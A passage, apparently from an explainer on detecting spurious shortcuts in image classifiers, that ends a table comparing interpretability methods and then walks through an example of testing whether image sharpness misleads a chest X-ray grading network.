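| Vitry and colleagues' method | Yes, if crops isolate it and it causes mistakes | Through example crops | Colour of digits |
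| ICON | It can show a gap, unless the signal follows the outcome | Only if the user supplied its label | Scanner settings, but not as a planted shortcut |
| *Hide and Seek* | It can show a decline in other concepts | No | None for the planted shortcut, a coloured block |

Combining methods could cover both tasks. The engineer could collect X-rays from a second hospital and use PlaneSpot to group the network's mistakes. Besides looking at the worst group, she could measure its images' sharpness, noise and compression, and read the scanner model from the files. She could then compare the results with those for correctly classified X-rays of the same grade. If the misclassified X-rays were consistently sharper, she could blur them slightly and check whether the logit for the correct grade rose.

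She could use the comparison to identify a possible signal and the change to test it, even if the difference were too small for her to see. She would still need X-rays in which the signal and the grade don't vary together, and a measurement that changes with the signal.
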